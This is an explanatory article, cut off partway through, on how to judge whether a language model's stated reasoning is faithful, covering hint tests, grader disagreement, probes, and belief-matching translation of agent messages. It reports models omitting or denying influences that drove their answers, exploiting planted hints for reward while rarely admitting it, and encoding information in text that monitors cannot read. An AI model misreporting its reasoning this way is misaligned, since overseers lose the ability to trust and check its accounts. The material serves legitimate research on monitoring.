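# Belief-matching and content-matching standards for judging whether an AI's reported reasoning is faithful

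## What a faithful report of reasoning would have to match

Some of the text a language model produces looks like an account of how it reached its answer. A model will usually list some steps before it gives the perimeter of a triangle, and it will give reasons if asked afterwards why it chose one option over another. Researchers call such an account faithful when it represents the process that produced the answer. They disagree about how to tell whether it does, and much of the disagreement is about what to compare the account with.

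People already rely on these accounts. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 research papers from 2024 and 2025 that work with step-by-step reasoning. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers base a method or safety argument on the assumption that the written steps reflect the model's internal computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

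### Activations and written steps

Current language models take in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and produce new tokens one at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position separately. At every layer and position, the network computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Activations carry the intermediate results of the computation, and the activations at the top of the stack determine which token is likely to come next.

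A step of reasoning can take place entirely in these numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found internal activity that represents Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

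A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

The model can use these written steps to compute its answer. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then becomes input for the next pass. Once the model has written "13", every layer can use it in the addition that follows. The text serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

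People can read the same text because the model learned to write from human writing. Korbak and colleagues argue that this training gives the model a strong tendency to use words in its chain of thought roughly as humans do. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a chain of thought as "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences, so nobody has to work out what a list of numbers stands for. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that this will last. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model could use its tokens with completely different meanings, which no reader could decode.

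A chain of thought that the model needs may also leave out something that mattered. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, describe a model that needs written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can diagnose a patient. The patient's age can then affect the diagnosis in a single forward pass, even if the chain never mentions it. In an easier case, the model might reach the diagnosis before it writes anything, and the whole chain could then be a rationalisation.

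### Three kinds of report

In what follows, a *report* is any text that someone offers as an account of how a model reached an output. A chain of thought is one kind. Another is the explanation given afterwards, when the answer already exists. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the difference as an order of dependence. With *x* for the question, *y* for the answer, *r* for the chain of thought and *z* for the later explanation, and with "~" for "is a sample from":

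- Chain of thought: *r* ~ p(*r* | *x*), then *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*, *r*)
- Explanation afterwards: *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *y*)

The answer *y* depends on the chain of thought *r* but not on *z*, the explanation given afterwards. Changing the chain of thought may therefore change the answer. The later explanation can be true or false of the answer, but it cannot have helped produce it.

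According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this may be because Claude learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do it without such guidance.

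The remaining kind is a description that a second model writes from the first model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short English text and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone. An activation oracle, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats alongside this method, is a second model that answers a user's questions about an activation. These descriptions can be wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the original text.

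A user may not see any of these in its original form. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that some providers release a summary in place of the raw chain of thought. A summary may drop the hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Faithful and plausible

Most of this research starts from a definition that is older than the current models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is about explanations of language software in general, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the faithfulness of an explanation as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

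An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Such a component will tend to write plausible text, but nothing ensures that the text reflects how the system decided. They also imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the program arrived at it. This may be the worst combination, since the explanation gives the judge a false reason to trust the prediction.

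They therefore conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who need the explanation do not already understand the model, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Users performing better with an explanation than without it is not enough to show that it is faithful either. Suppose a system marks random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with marked punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though each marking falsely implies that the model relied on the marked text.

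### What the definition leaves open

Separating the two properties establishes what faithfulness is not, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged that the definition of what it is was unfinished. They asked what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes. They found that existing tests relied on assumptions instead of answering these questions. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A third, used by methods that score input words by importance, is that each part of the input contributes independently.

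These assumptions let a researcher draw conclusions about reasoning from behaviour, but they are rather doubtful. The school method and Claude's two parallel paths are different ways of adding, yet both give 95 for 36 + 59.

Later work fills the gap in different ways. Li and colleagues count a written step as faithful when the model's activations encode its content *and* that encoding helps cause the output. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how information moves through the model's internal states over time with how the visible text gradually expresses it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by *simulatability*, which is how much a report helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, without looking inside the model. All three standards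 are called faithfulness, but a chain of thought could do well on one and badly on another.

The definition also doesn't specify how much a report must contain. A complete account would be useless because, as Bürger and colleagues remark, it would be a transcript of every computation in the network. They require only the key factors that shaped the answer, and concede that "key" has no precise meaning yet. Barez and colleagues require a correct causal abstraction, a simplified model of the computation that includes all the causally important factors and gets the relations between them right. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) allows more omissions, arguing that a chain that fails to mention an influential hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any explanation in ordinary language compresses what it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier argued that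 if every explanation simplifies, there will always be some input on which it departs from the reasoning, so a yes-or-no test will eventually fail every method. They called for judging faithfulness by degree instead.

An explanation can also contain the information that produced a decision and still mislead a person who reads it in the normal way. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Their main example was a type of system in which a selector picks out some words of a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. By the usual criterion the selected words are a faithful explanation, since the predictor had nothing else to go on. But the selector could make the decision itself and pass it on in code, for instance by picking words near the beginning for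 one class and near the end for the other. The predictor would then use the positions and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg called this a Trojan explanation. To test whether the positions could carry such a code, they trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. On film reviews, for one of the systems, it reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not take this as proof that the predictor used the code, only that nothing in the method prevented it.

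### Three standards

The three standards below each settle what to compare with what.

- **Content-matching:** a report is faithful if its statements are true of the model's internal state or process.
- **Belief-matching:** a report is faithful if it gives a listener the right beliefs.
- **Intervention test:** a report passes if, when someone changes an input, an internal state or the report itself, the effects are those the report implies.

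| Standard | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content-matching | The report's statements and the model's internal state or process | Access to the internal state |
| Belief-matching | The beliefs a listener forms and the beliefs the listener ought to form | A listener, and a way to establish which beliefs are right |
| Intervention test | The observed effects of a change and the effects the report implies | The power to intervene |

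Content-matching is closest to the wording of the 2020 definition, but it requires extensive access to the model. Even with full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Belief-matching comes from research on translation. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) wanted to translate into English the messages that artificial agents send one another as lists of numbers. They had no dictionary, so they proposed to count an English phrase as a translation of a message if a listener would come to believe the same thing about the world from either one. A translation should therefore produce the same beliefs as the original message, while a report of reasoning should produce true beliefs about how the model reached its answer. The *listener* may be a person, another model or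 an idealised reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. A plausible report only has to convince the listener, but under belief-matching a convincing report fails if what the listener comes to believe is false.

Replacing Texas with California is an intervention on an internal state of the model. If the model had reported that it first identified the U.S. state and then recalled its capital, that report would lead us to expect the change to "Sacramento." Other interventions don't require access to the model's internals, since anyone who can edit the prompt can remove a sentence and ask again.

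In practice, the two standards need overlapping kinds of evidence. The definition Li and colleagues use is a form of content-matching, but testing its causal half requires interventions. They also warn against using evidence for one property to support a claim about another.

### One answer, four reports

A single case is enough to show how the standards differ. A model receives a multiple-choice question with options A to D, along with a note that names option B. The model answers B because of the note; without it, the model would have chosen C. This set-up follows real experiments. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), for example, added hints to questions for 12 models. Bürger and colleagues point out that intervention experiments show how often a hint influences a model's answers, but cannot establish that it influenced any particular answer. The case here is simpler because we stipulate that the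 note influenced the answer.

Now suppose that the model gives one of four reports. The wording is invented.

**Report 1** reads: "The note gives B as the answer, so I will go with B." It mentions the note and presents it as the reason for the choice.

**Report 2** reads: "There is a note that names B. Option B fits the facts in the question." Both sentences are true, and the model did register the note. But the report contains no claim about whether the note or the facts led to the answer. A reader would naturally suppose that the model chose B by checking the options against the facts, and that the note did not matter.

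**Report 3** is a chain of thought that includes the sentence "Compare the dates once more before deciding." An English speaker would read this as a remark about dates, but in this model's chains of thought the words "compare the dates" have a private use, recording that the note names B. The later steps depend on that exact wording. If someone replaces it with a synonym, such as "check the years again", the model no longer arrives at B. Korbak and colleagues raised the possibility that tokens might have meanings people cannot decode, as in this case, which also resembles the coded selections of a Trojan explanation.

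**Report 4** reads, "The note had no influence on my answer." Like Reports 1 and 2, it mentions the note, but it is the only one of the four that denies the influence outright.

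## Comparing what the report says with what is in the model

To apply content-matching, an evaluator splits the report into claims, gathers evidence about the model from other sources, and uses it to mark each claim true or false. The evaluator then looks through the evidence for anything that shaped the answer and marks as missing whatever the report leaves out.

In the invented case of the note that names option B, we know what caused the answer. Report 1, which gives the note as the reason, is true, and Report 4, which denies the note's influence, is false. Report 2 mentions the note and adds that B fits the facts. Nothing in it is false, but it leaves out the note's influence. We can't judge whether Report 3 is true until we decide what "compare the dates" means in that model's chains of thought. A later section discusses that problem.

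With a real model the evaluator has to find the cause of the answer first, and this is usually the hard part.

### False claims and missing ones

A single faithfulness score tends to merge two demands, that the report says nothing false and that it leaves out nothing important. Barez and colleagues list these separately and require both. They say a chain of thought must be sound, every step must be causally relevant (a step should not be there if the model would give the same answer with it negated), and the chain must disclose all the causes that matter.

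Their own examples show how an omission differs from a false step. In one, the prompt gives a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a wrong hint that the sides add up to 32. A model might copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, which is an omission. In another, the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter, without mentioning the change. The written step is false because the model did not use 16 to get its answer.

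Omissions are harder for a grader to notice than illogical steps. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. In one test, the researchers replaced a step with a plausible but illogical one and showed it to three language models along with the steps before it. The models caught between 82.7% and 94.7% of the replacements, but also rejected between 10.4% and 29.6% of the correct originals. In the other test, the researchers deleted steps from the middle of the solution. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, the models gave an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

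"False" in this experiment means illogical, and a logical step can still be untrue of the model that wrote it. The result for omissions probably does carry over to reports of a model's reasoning. The problem may well be worse there, because a judge who knows mathematics could work out which steps a proof needs, whereas nobody can work out from Report 2 alone that the note decided the answer.

### The hint test

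Researchers avoid this problem by planting the influence themselves. The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts with the options reordered so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the chains of thought defended the wrong answers without mentioning the order of the options.

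Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this into the test that most later work uses, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Read the chain of thought from the run with the hint, and count it as faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

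The questions came from MMLU, which covers a broad range of exam subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The six types of hint included a suggestion from someone the model might defer to, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young reports results for two models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had switched its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief. In a further experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

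The hint test needs a run without the hint as well as one with it, because the model might have chosen the hinted option anyway. A switch to that option when the hint is added is evidence that the hint made a difference, although some models change their answers after any small change of wording, so a few switches may be accidents. Comparing the answers doesn't show whether the report is faithful, so someone still has to read the chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges the hint. The test is therefore a form of content-matching that uses evidence from an intervention. It checks only whether the chain acknowledges the hint, and a chain that does could still be wrong about everything else.

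Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and found much more variation than the two original figures suggest. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by type of hint, from 35.5% for the models' own supposed earlier answers to 79.4% for hints based on improperly obtained information. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Final answers are shorter, which may explain part of the gap, but a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. A later section covers a more recent hint experiment on English descriptions of activations.

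### Graders who disagree

Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. The two studies used different prompts and different versions of the model, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But changing the grader alone can produce a gap this large.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave three automatic graders the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. The first grader searched the text for 38 patterns such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns and passed whatever they missed to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness rate was 74.4% with the patterns alone, 82.6% with the patterns and the panel, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4, a range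 of 12.9 percentage points.

For hints from someone the model might want to please, the panel method counted 97.3% of the chains as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The two gave the same verdict on 56.5% of these 2,034 cases, which sounds better than it is. Two graders who said "faithful" at those rates, but did so at random, would agree on about 53.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

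κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The highest kappa for any type of hint was 0.42.

In 883 of those 2,034 cases, the panel method accepted a chain that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. In a typical case, the model writes that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says that it also arrives at B. The patterns match the mention of the professor, so the chain passes. Claude Sonnet 4 treats the analysis as the stated reason and rejects the chain. Young calls these two criteria *mention* and *dependence*, and considers both defensible.

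For content-matching, though, dependence seems the better criterion. In all of these cases the answer changed after the hint appeared, and the claim to check is that the hint contributed to the answer. A chain that mentions the professor but attributes its answer to the chemistry is close to Report 2. A search for mentions could even pass Report 4, which names the note only to deny its influence. But judging dependence takes more interpretation, and Claude Sonnet 4 was sometimes lenient. For example, it accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of a metadata hint. There were no human labels to show which grader was right more often.

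The choice of grader also affects how models compare. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A faithfulness ranking means little unless the same grader scored every model, and even then it may hold only under that grader's criterion.

### Whether an omission makes a report unfaithful

Suppose that all graders agree that a chain leaves out the hint. It is still a matter of dispute whether the chain is unfaithful.

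Barez and colleagues think the mismatch between a chain of thought and the model's computation is a problem, and they attribute it partly to how transformers work. A transformer carries out many processes in parallel. For 24 ÷ 3, it may recall the fact, use the multiplication table and compute the division all at once, but a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences and can present at most one of these routes. The text will therefore tend to be a partial account, written to sound reasonable. They conclude that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation unless something else confirms it, although they would keep it for other uses, such as letting an expert check the argument.

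Zaman and Srivastava draw a different conclusion from the same fact about transformers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* treats the missing hint as a result of lossy compression, which makes a chain of thought incomplete but not false. They consider the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, but not a measure of faithfulness.

The supporting experiments used three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint test labelled at least 80% of the chains unfaithful, and two other tests were then applied to those chains. The first replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Llama-3.2-3B's chains passed in roughly 20 to 40% of cases, and the other two models' chains mostly stayed below 20%. The second retrains the model to forget a single step of the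 chain, and counts the chain as faithful if forgetting any one step changes the answer the model gives without a chain. More chains passed this test. With the professor hint, the pass rate among cases that could go through the test was 65.1% to 94.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, depending on the dataset, and 0% to 33.6% for gemma-3-4b.

These figures show that many chains that omit the hint still affect the answer, but not that the chains are accurate. Both tests measure whether the text, or the knowledge behind one of its steps, affects the answer, and a misleading argument can do that too. The forgetting test is also lenient, because a chain of any length passes if just one of its steps matters.

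Zaman and Srivastava also wanted to know whether models would mention the hint if they had more room. Longer chains are hard to force, so they sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. With *n* for the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer and *c* for the number of those that mention the hint, the score for one question is

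faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, and the other two models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign of incompleteness, on the grounds that a truly unfaithful model would stay flat.

This reading is open to doubt because the score rises with *k* whenever a model mentions the hint at all. If a model did so in 13% of its chains, independently each time, the score at *k* = 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A high score therefore shows that the model occasionally mentions the hint, but not that a particular chain left it out for lack of space. A user also normally sees only one chain. With the other two types of hint, an answer in the metadata and black squares beside the suggested option, the score hardly rose with *k*, and Zaman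 and Srivastava accept that more attempts do not help in those settings.

Their most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment in which they gave each model the question without the hint, but with the chain it had written when the hint was there. The hinted answer became more likely, even though these chains never mention the hint. In such cases the hint shaped the argument in the chain, and that argument then helped to produce the answer.

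So the reply succeeds against the claim that a chain without the hint must be a fabrication. The July 2026 conference version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims roughly that much, and adds that some chains may well be unfaithful. But compression is a weak reason for omitting the hint, because a good summary drops what matters least, and in these cases the hint changed the answer. It seems better to report the two findings separately, as "nothing false found" and "a decisive factor missing", than to argue over which of them should be called "unfaithful".

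### Contradictory answers without a hint

A planted hint is artificial, and a model might treat it differently from the influences present in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains of thought without planting hints. In separate conversations, they asked models paired questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the correct answer to one is Yes and to the other is No.

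In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to decide whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered No. When the researchers reversed the question, it wrote that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and again answered No. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered No 198 times to the original and 126 times to the reverse. Each chain of reasoning looks reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that something neither one mentions favours No.

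The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that kind leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

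| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints only 25% of the time, but it is nearly perfect on the test by Arcuschin and colleagues, with two unfaithful pairs. The two rates have different denominators. The hint test covers only cases where an influence changed the answer, and measures how many chains of thought mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the great majority on which the model was consistent. A low rate on their test may mean that the model rarely has a leaning that affects its answers, and is weak evidence of whether it would disclose one.

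The evidence is also less direct than with a hint, because nobody knows what caused the answers. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reach a different answer by the reasoning its chain reports. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this possibility, but they point out that the leanings are systematic, with models sometimes keeping the same facts for one version of a question and altering them for the other, and that the leaning was partly detectable in the activations before the chain began. They call what they measure *behavioural faithfulness*. Consistent answers are necessary but not sufficient for a chain to match the internal computation.

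### Reading the activations

To detect a leaning in the activations, researchers need a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as which option the model will eventually choose. They collect activations from many runs, label each with the property, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test, the activations contain information about the property.

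In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished chains of thought. They compared the probes with a monitor, another language model that read the same unfinished text and judged whether the text had reached an answer. On the easier MMLU questions, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. In effect, the reasoning model had settled on an answer but kept writing as if it had not. On the harder GPQA questions, both the probes and the monitor began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, as expected if the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

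Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the same kind of gap step by step in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. Instead of a trained probe, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token the model would produce from there. They treated the model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied widely with the type of problem. It was 91.4% for one model on a set of logic puzzles and 4.4% for another on a set of planning problems. Of the mismatches, 58% were steps written after the internal answer had stabilised.

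The 61.9% average reflects only whether the text and the model match on whether the answer is settled yet, so it does not mean that 61.9% of the steps are true. A model that has settled on an answer and checks it before stating it would count as mismatched, although it may have written nothing false. To test whether the late steps were useful checks, the researchers replaced their text with other text, and accuracy barely changed (−0.002). Much of this text therefore seems to contribute nothing to accuracy, but whether it misreports anything depends on whether we take continued deliberation as a claim to be undecided.

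More generally, finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. A good probe would detect "the note names B" in every run in which the model had read the note, including runs in which it ignored the note and chose C. To show that the model uses the information, one has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes. This is why the definition of Li, Ma and colleagues in the previous section requires a causal effect as well as an encoding.

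Li, Yang and colleagues did this by subtracting the direction in the activations that corresponds to the answer token. With *h* for the activation, *d* for that direction (a vector of length 1) and *α* for the strength of the change:

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Answers changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, in up to 55% of cases, depending on the model and the task, so the direction does affect the output. But the researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever had the largest effect. At a strength of 1, the formula removes the answer component. At 10, it replaces the component with one nine times as large that points the other way, a much larger change that could disrupt the model in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that their choice may overstate the effect.

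Other work tries to compare more of the reasoning than the answer alone. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds two graphs for each chain, with one node per sentence. The internal graph traces which features inside the network contributed to selected words of each sentence. The external graph is supposed to represent the visible text, but it also consists of the model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The distance between the two graphs is the score for unfaithfulness. The method therefore compares two kinds of internal data and does not take into account what a person would understand from the sentences.

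*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, from October 2026, describes a way to put a model's activations into words so that they can be compared with its written reasoning. The method translates each activation into the words it makes the model more likely to write later, and tracks these words across the layers and across five phases of the chain of thought. In faithful chains, the internal and visible words developed more similarly than in unfaithful ones, especially towards the end. A classifier trained on the internal patterns reached an average balanced accuracy of about 0.74, against 0.5 for guessing. The best alternative methods reached about 0.65, and small language models that judged from the text alone scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

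Two features of the set-up limit what this shows about content-matching. First, the researchers fed finished chains, most of them written by other models, to Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B and recorded the activations there, so they mostly measured how one model processes another model's chain. Second, the labels that the classifier learned to predict came from the text. In one of the two benchmarks, expert annotators had judged the chains by reading them. In the other, a chain counted as faithful if it acknowledged a planted hint, and a chain that did not mention the hint received the same label as one that invented a source for the answer.

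## Translating machine messages by the beliefs they produce

Andreas and colleagues designed belief-matching to translate the vectors that artificial agents exchange into words, without examining how the agents compute them. A probe can't translate an unknown vector, because it only detects properties that the researcher already has in mind.

### Messages without a dictionary

In one of their games, two agents must each drive a car to a goal without colliding, and neither can see the other's car. At every step, each agent uses its own position, its memory and the other agent's last message to choose an action and produce a new message of 64 numbers. Training adjusts the messages to increase the agents' shared reward, without anyone specifying what the numbers should mean. Andreas and colleagues call the resulting code *neuralese*. The agents might be exchanging exact coordinates or only announcing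 when they enter and leave the intersection. Either strategy could prevent collisions, and a person could not tell from the numbers which one the agents use.

Some language-model agents now communicate in a similar way. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes agents that pass their final hidden states to one another instead of text. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), such messages are roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as dense in information as words, but people need extra tools to interpret them.

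Machine translation systems are usually trained on parallel texts, which express the same content in two languages. Andreas and colleagues had none for neuralese, but they had examples of agents playing with agents and of people playing with people. They could have translated each vector as the phrase people use most often in the same situations. This method fails if people and agents choose to talk about different things. Andreas and colleagues illustrate this in the slides for a talk on the work, where speakers of two languages respond to a difficult formula. A speaker of the first language says "not sure". One speaker of the second says "dunno", but more say "yes". A translator that counted which responses occur together would translate "not sure" as "yes".

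*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless classifies this work as relying on parallel data, because the agent messages and English phrases come from the same games. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as parallel. The method requires both languages to be about the same set of situations, but it does not assume that two messages mean the same thing because they occurred in the same situation.

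### From a message to a belief

Suppose the speaker is in state *s*, which the listener cannot see, and sends message *z*. The listener has an observation of its own, *c*. An ideal listener can work out the probability of each possible state with Bayes' rule:

β(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, c)

The sum runs over every state *s′* the speaker might be in. The prior p(s, c) is how often a state and an observation occur together, and the speaker model p(z | s) is how likely a speaker in state *s* is to send *z*. The result, β, is the listener's *posterior*, its belief after the message. Andreas and colleagues treat this posterior as the message's meaning. They can compare a vector with a phrase by calculating the posterior for each.

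To measure how far apart two posteriors are, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(s) ln [β(s) / β′(s)]

Here β is the belief produced by the original message and β′ is the belief produced by the translation. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. It becomes large if a state that is probable under β is improbable under β′. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

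### Translating "hexagon"

Andreas and colleagues illustrate the choice of standard with two small languages and a game. The blue language has the words "square", "hexagon" and "circle". The red language has only "few", for the square, and "many", for the hexagon and the circle. The square and the hexagon are large, and the circle is small. In the game, the speaker secretly receives one of the three shapes and sends a word to the listener, who pulls one of two levers, "large" or "small", to match the shape's size. Two players who use the blue language can always succeed. Two who use the red language can succeed at most two times in three, because "many" covers one large shape and one small one.

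How should a translator render the blue word "hexagon" in red? If all three shapes are equally likely, the posteriors are:

| Word | Square | Hexagon | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" (blue) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "many" (red) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "few" (red) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the hexagon has any probability under the original word, so each divergence has a single term:

- "many": 1 × ln(1 / ½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats
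- "few": 1 × ln(1 / 0), which is infinite

By this measure "many" is better, because it leaves the listener unsure but does not rule out the truth, whereas "few" makes the listener certain of the wrong shape. Yet a listener who hears "few" will pull the "large" lever, which is correct for a hexagon, while one who hears "many" has to guess which lever to pull.

Andreas and colleagues call an approach *semantic* if it identifies a message's meaning with the listener's beliefs about the speaker's state, and *pragmatic* if it identifies the meaning with the listener's actions. They say that a pragmatic translator would be the natural choice if the only goal were for people and agents to work together as well as possible. They chose the semantic approach because they also wanted users to form "true beliefs about the systems' computational processes and representational abstractions". True beliefs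 are also useful in practice, because the false belief that the shape is a square is harmless when the only question is its size but would lead to a mistake if someone asked how many sides it has.

### Scoring a phrase across contexts

A translation has to work in more than one context, so the final score averages the divergence:

q(z, z′) = Σ p(s, c | z, z′) KL(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c))

The weight p(s, c | z, z′) is proportional to p(s, c) p(z | s) p(z′ | s). A situation gets more weight if it is common and speakers in it are likely to use both messages. The best translation of *z* is the phrase *z′* with the lowest *q*.

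Taken literally, the formula is undefined for "hexagon" and "few", because no shape has both names and so every weight is zero. The infinite value given above is the divergence alone. This gap in the formula matters less in practice, because a learned speaker model will rarely give a word a probability of exactly zero. If red speakers called the hexagon "few" 1% of the time, the formula would give ln 101, or about 4.6 nats, for "few" and about 0.70 for "many".

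With photographs or road maps, there are too many possible states to sum over. The algorithm, which Andreas (2018), in *Learning from Language*, sets out in full, estimates *q* from samples:

1. Draw combinations of a speaker state and a listener observation from the prior.
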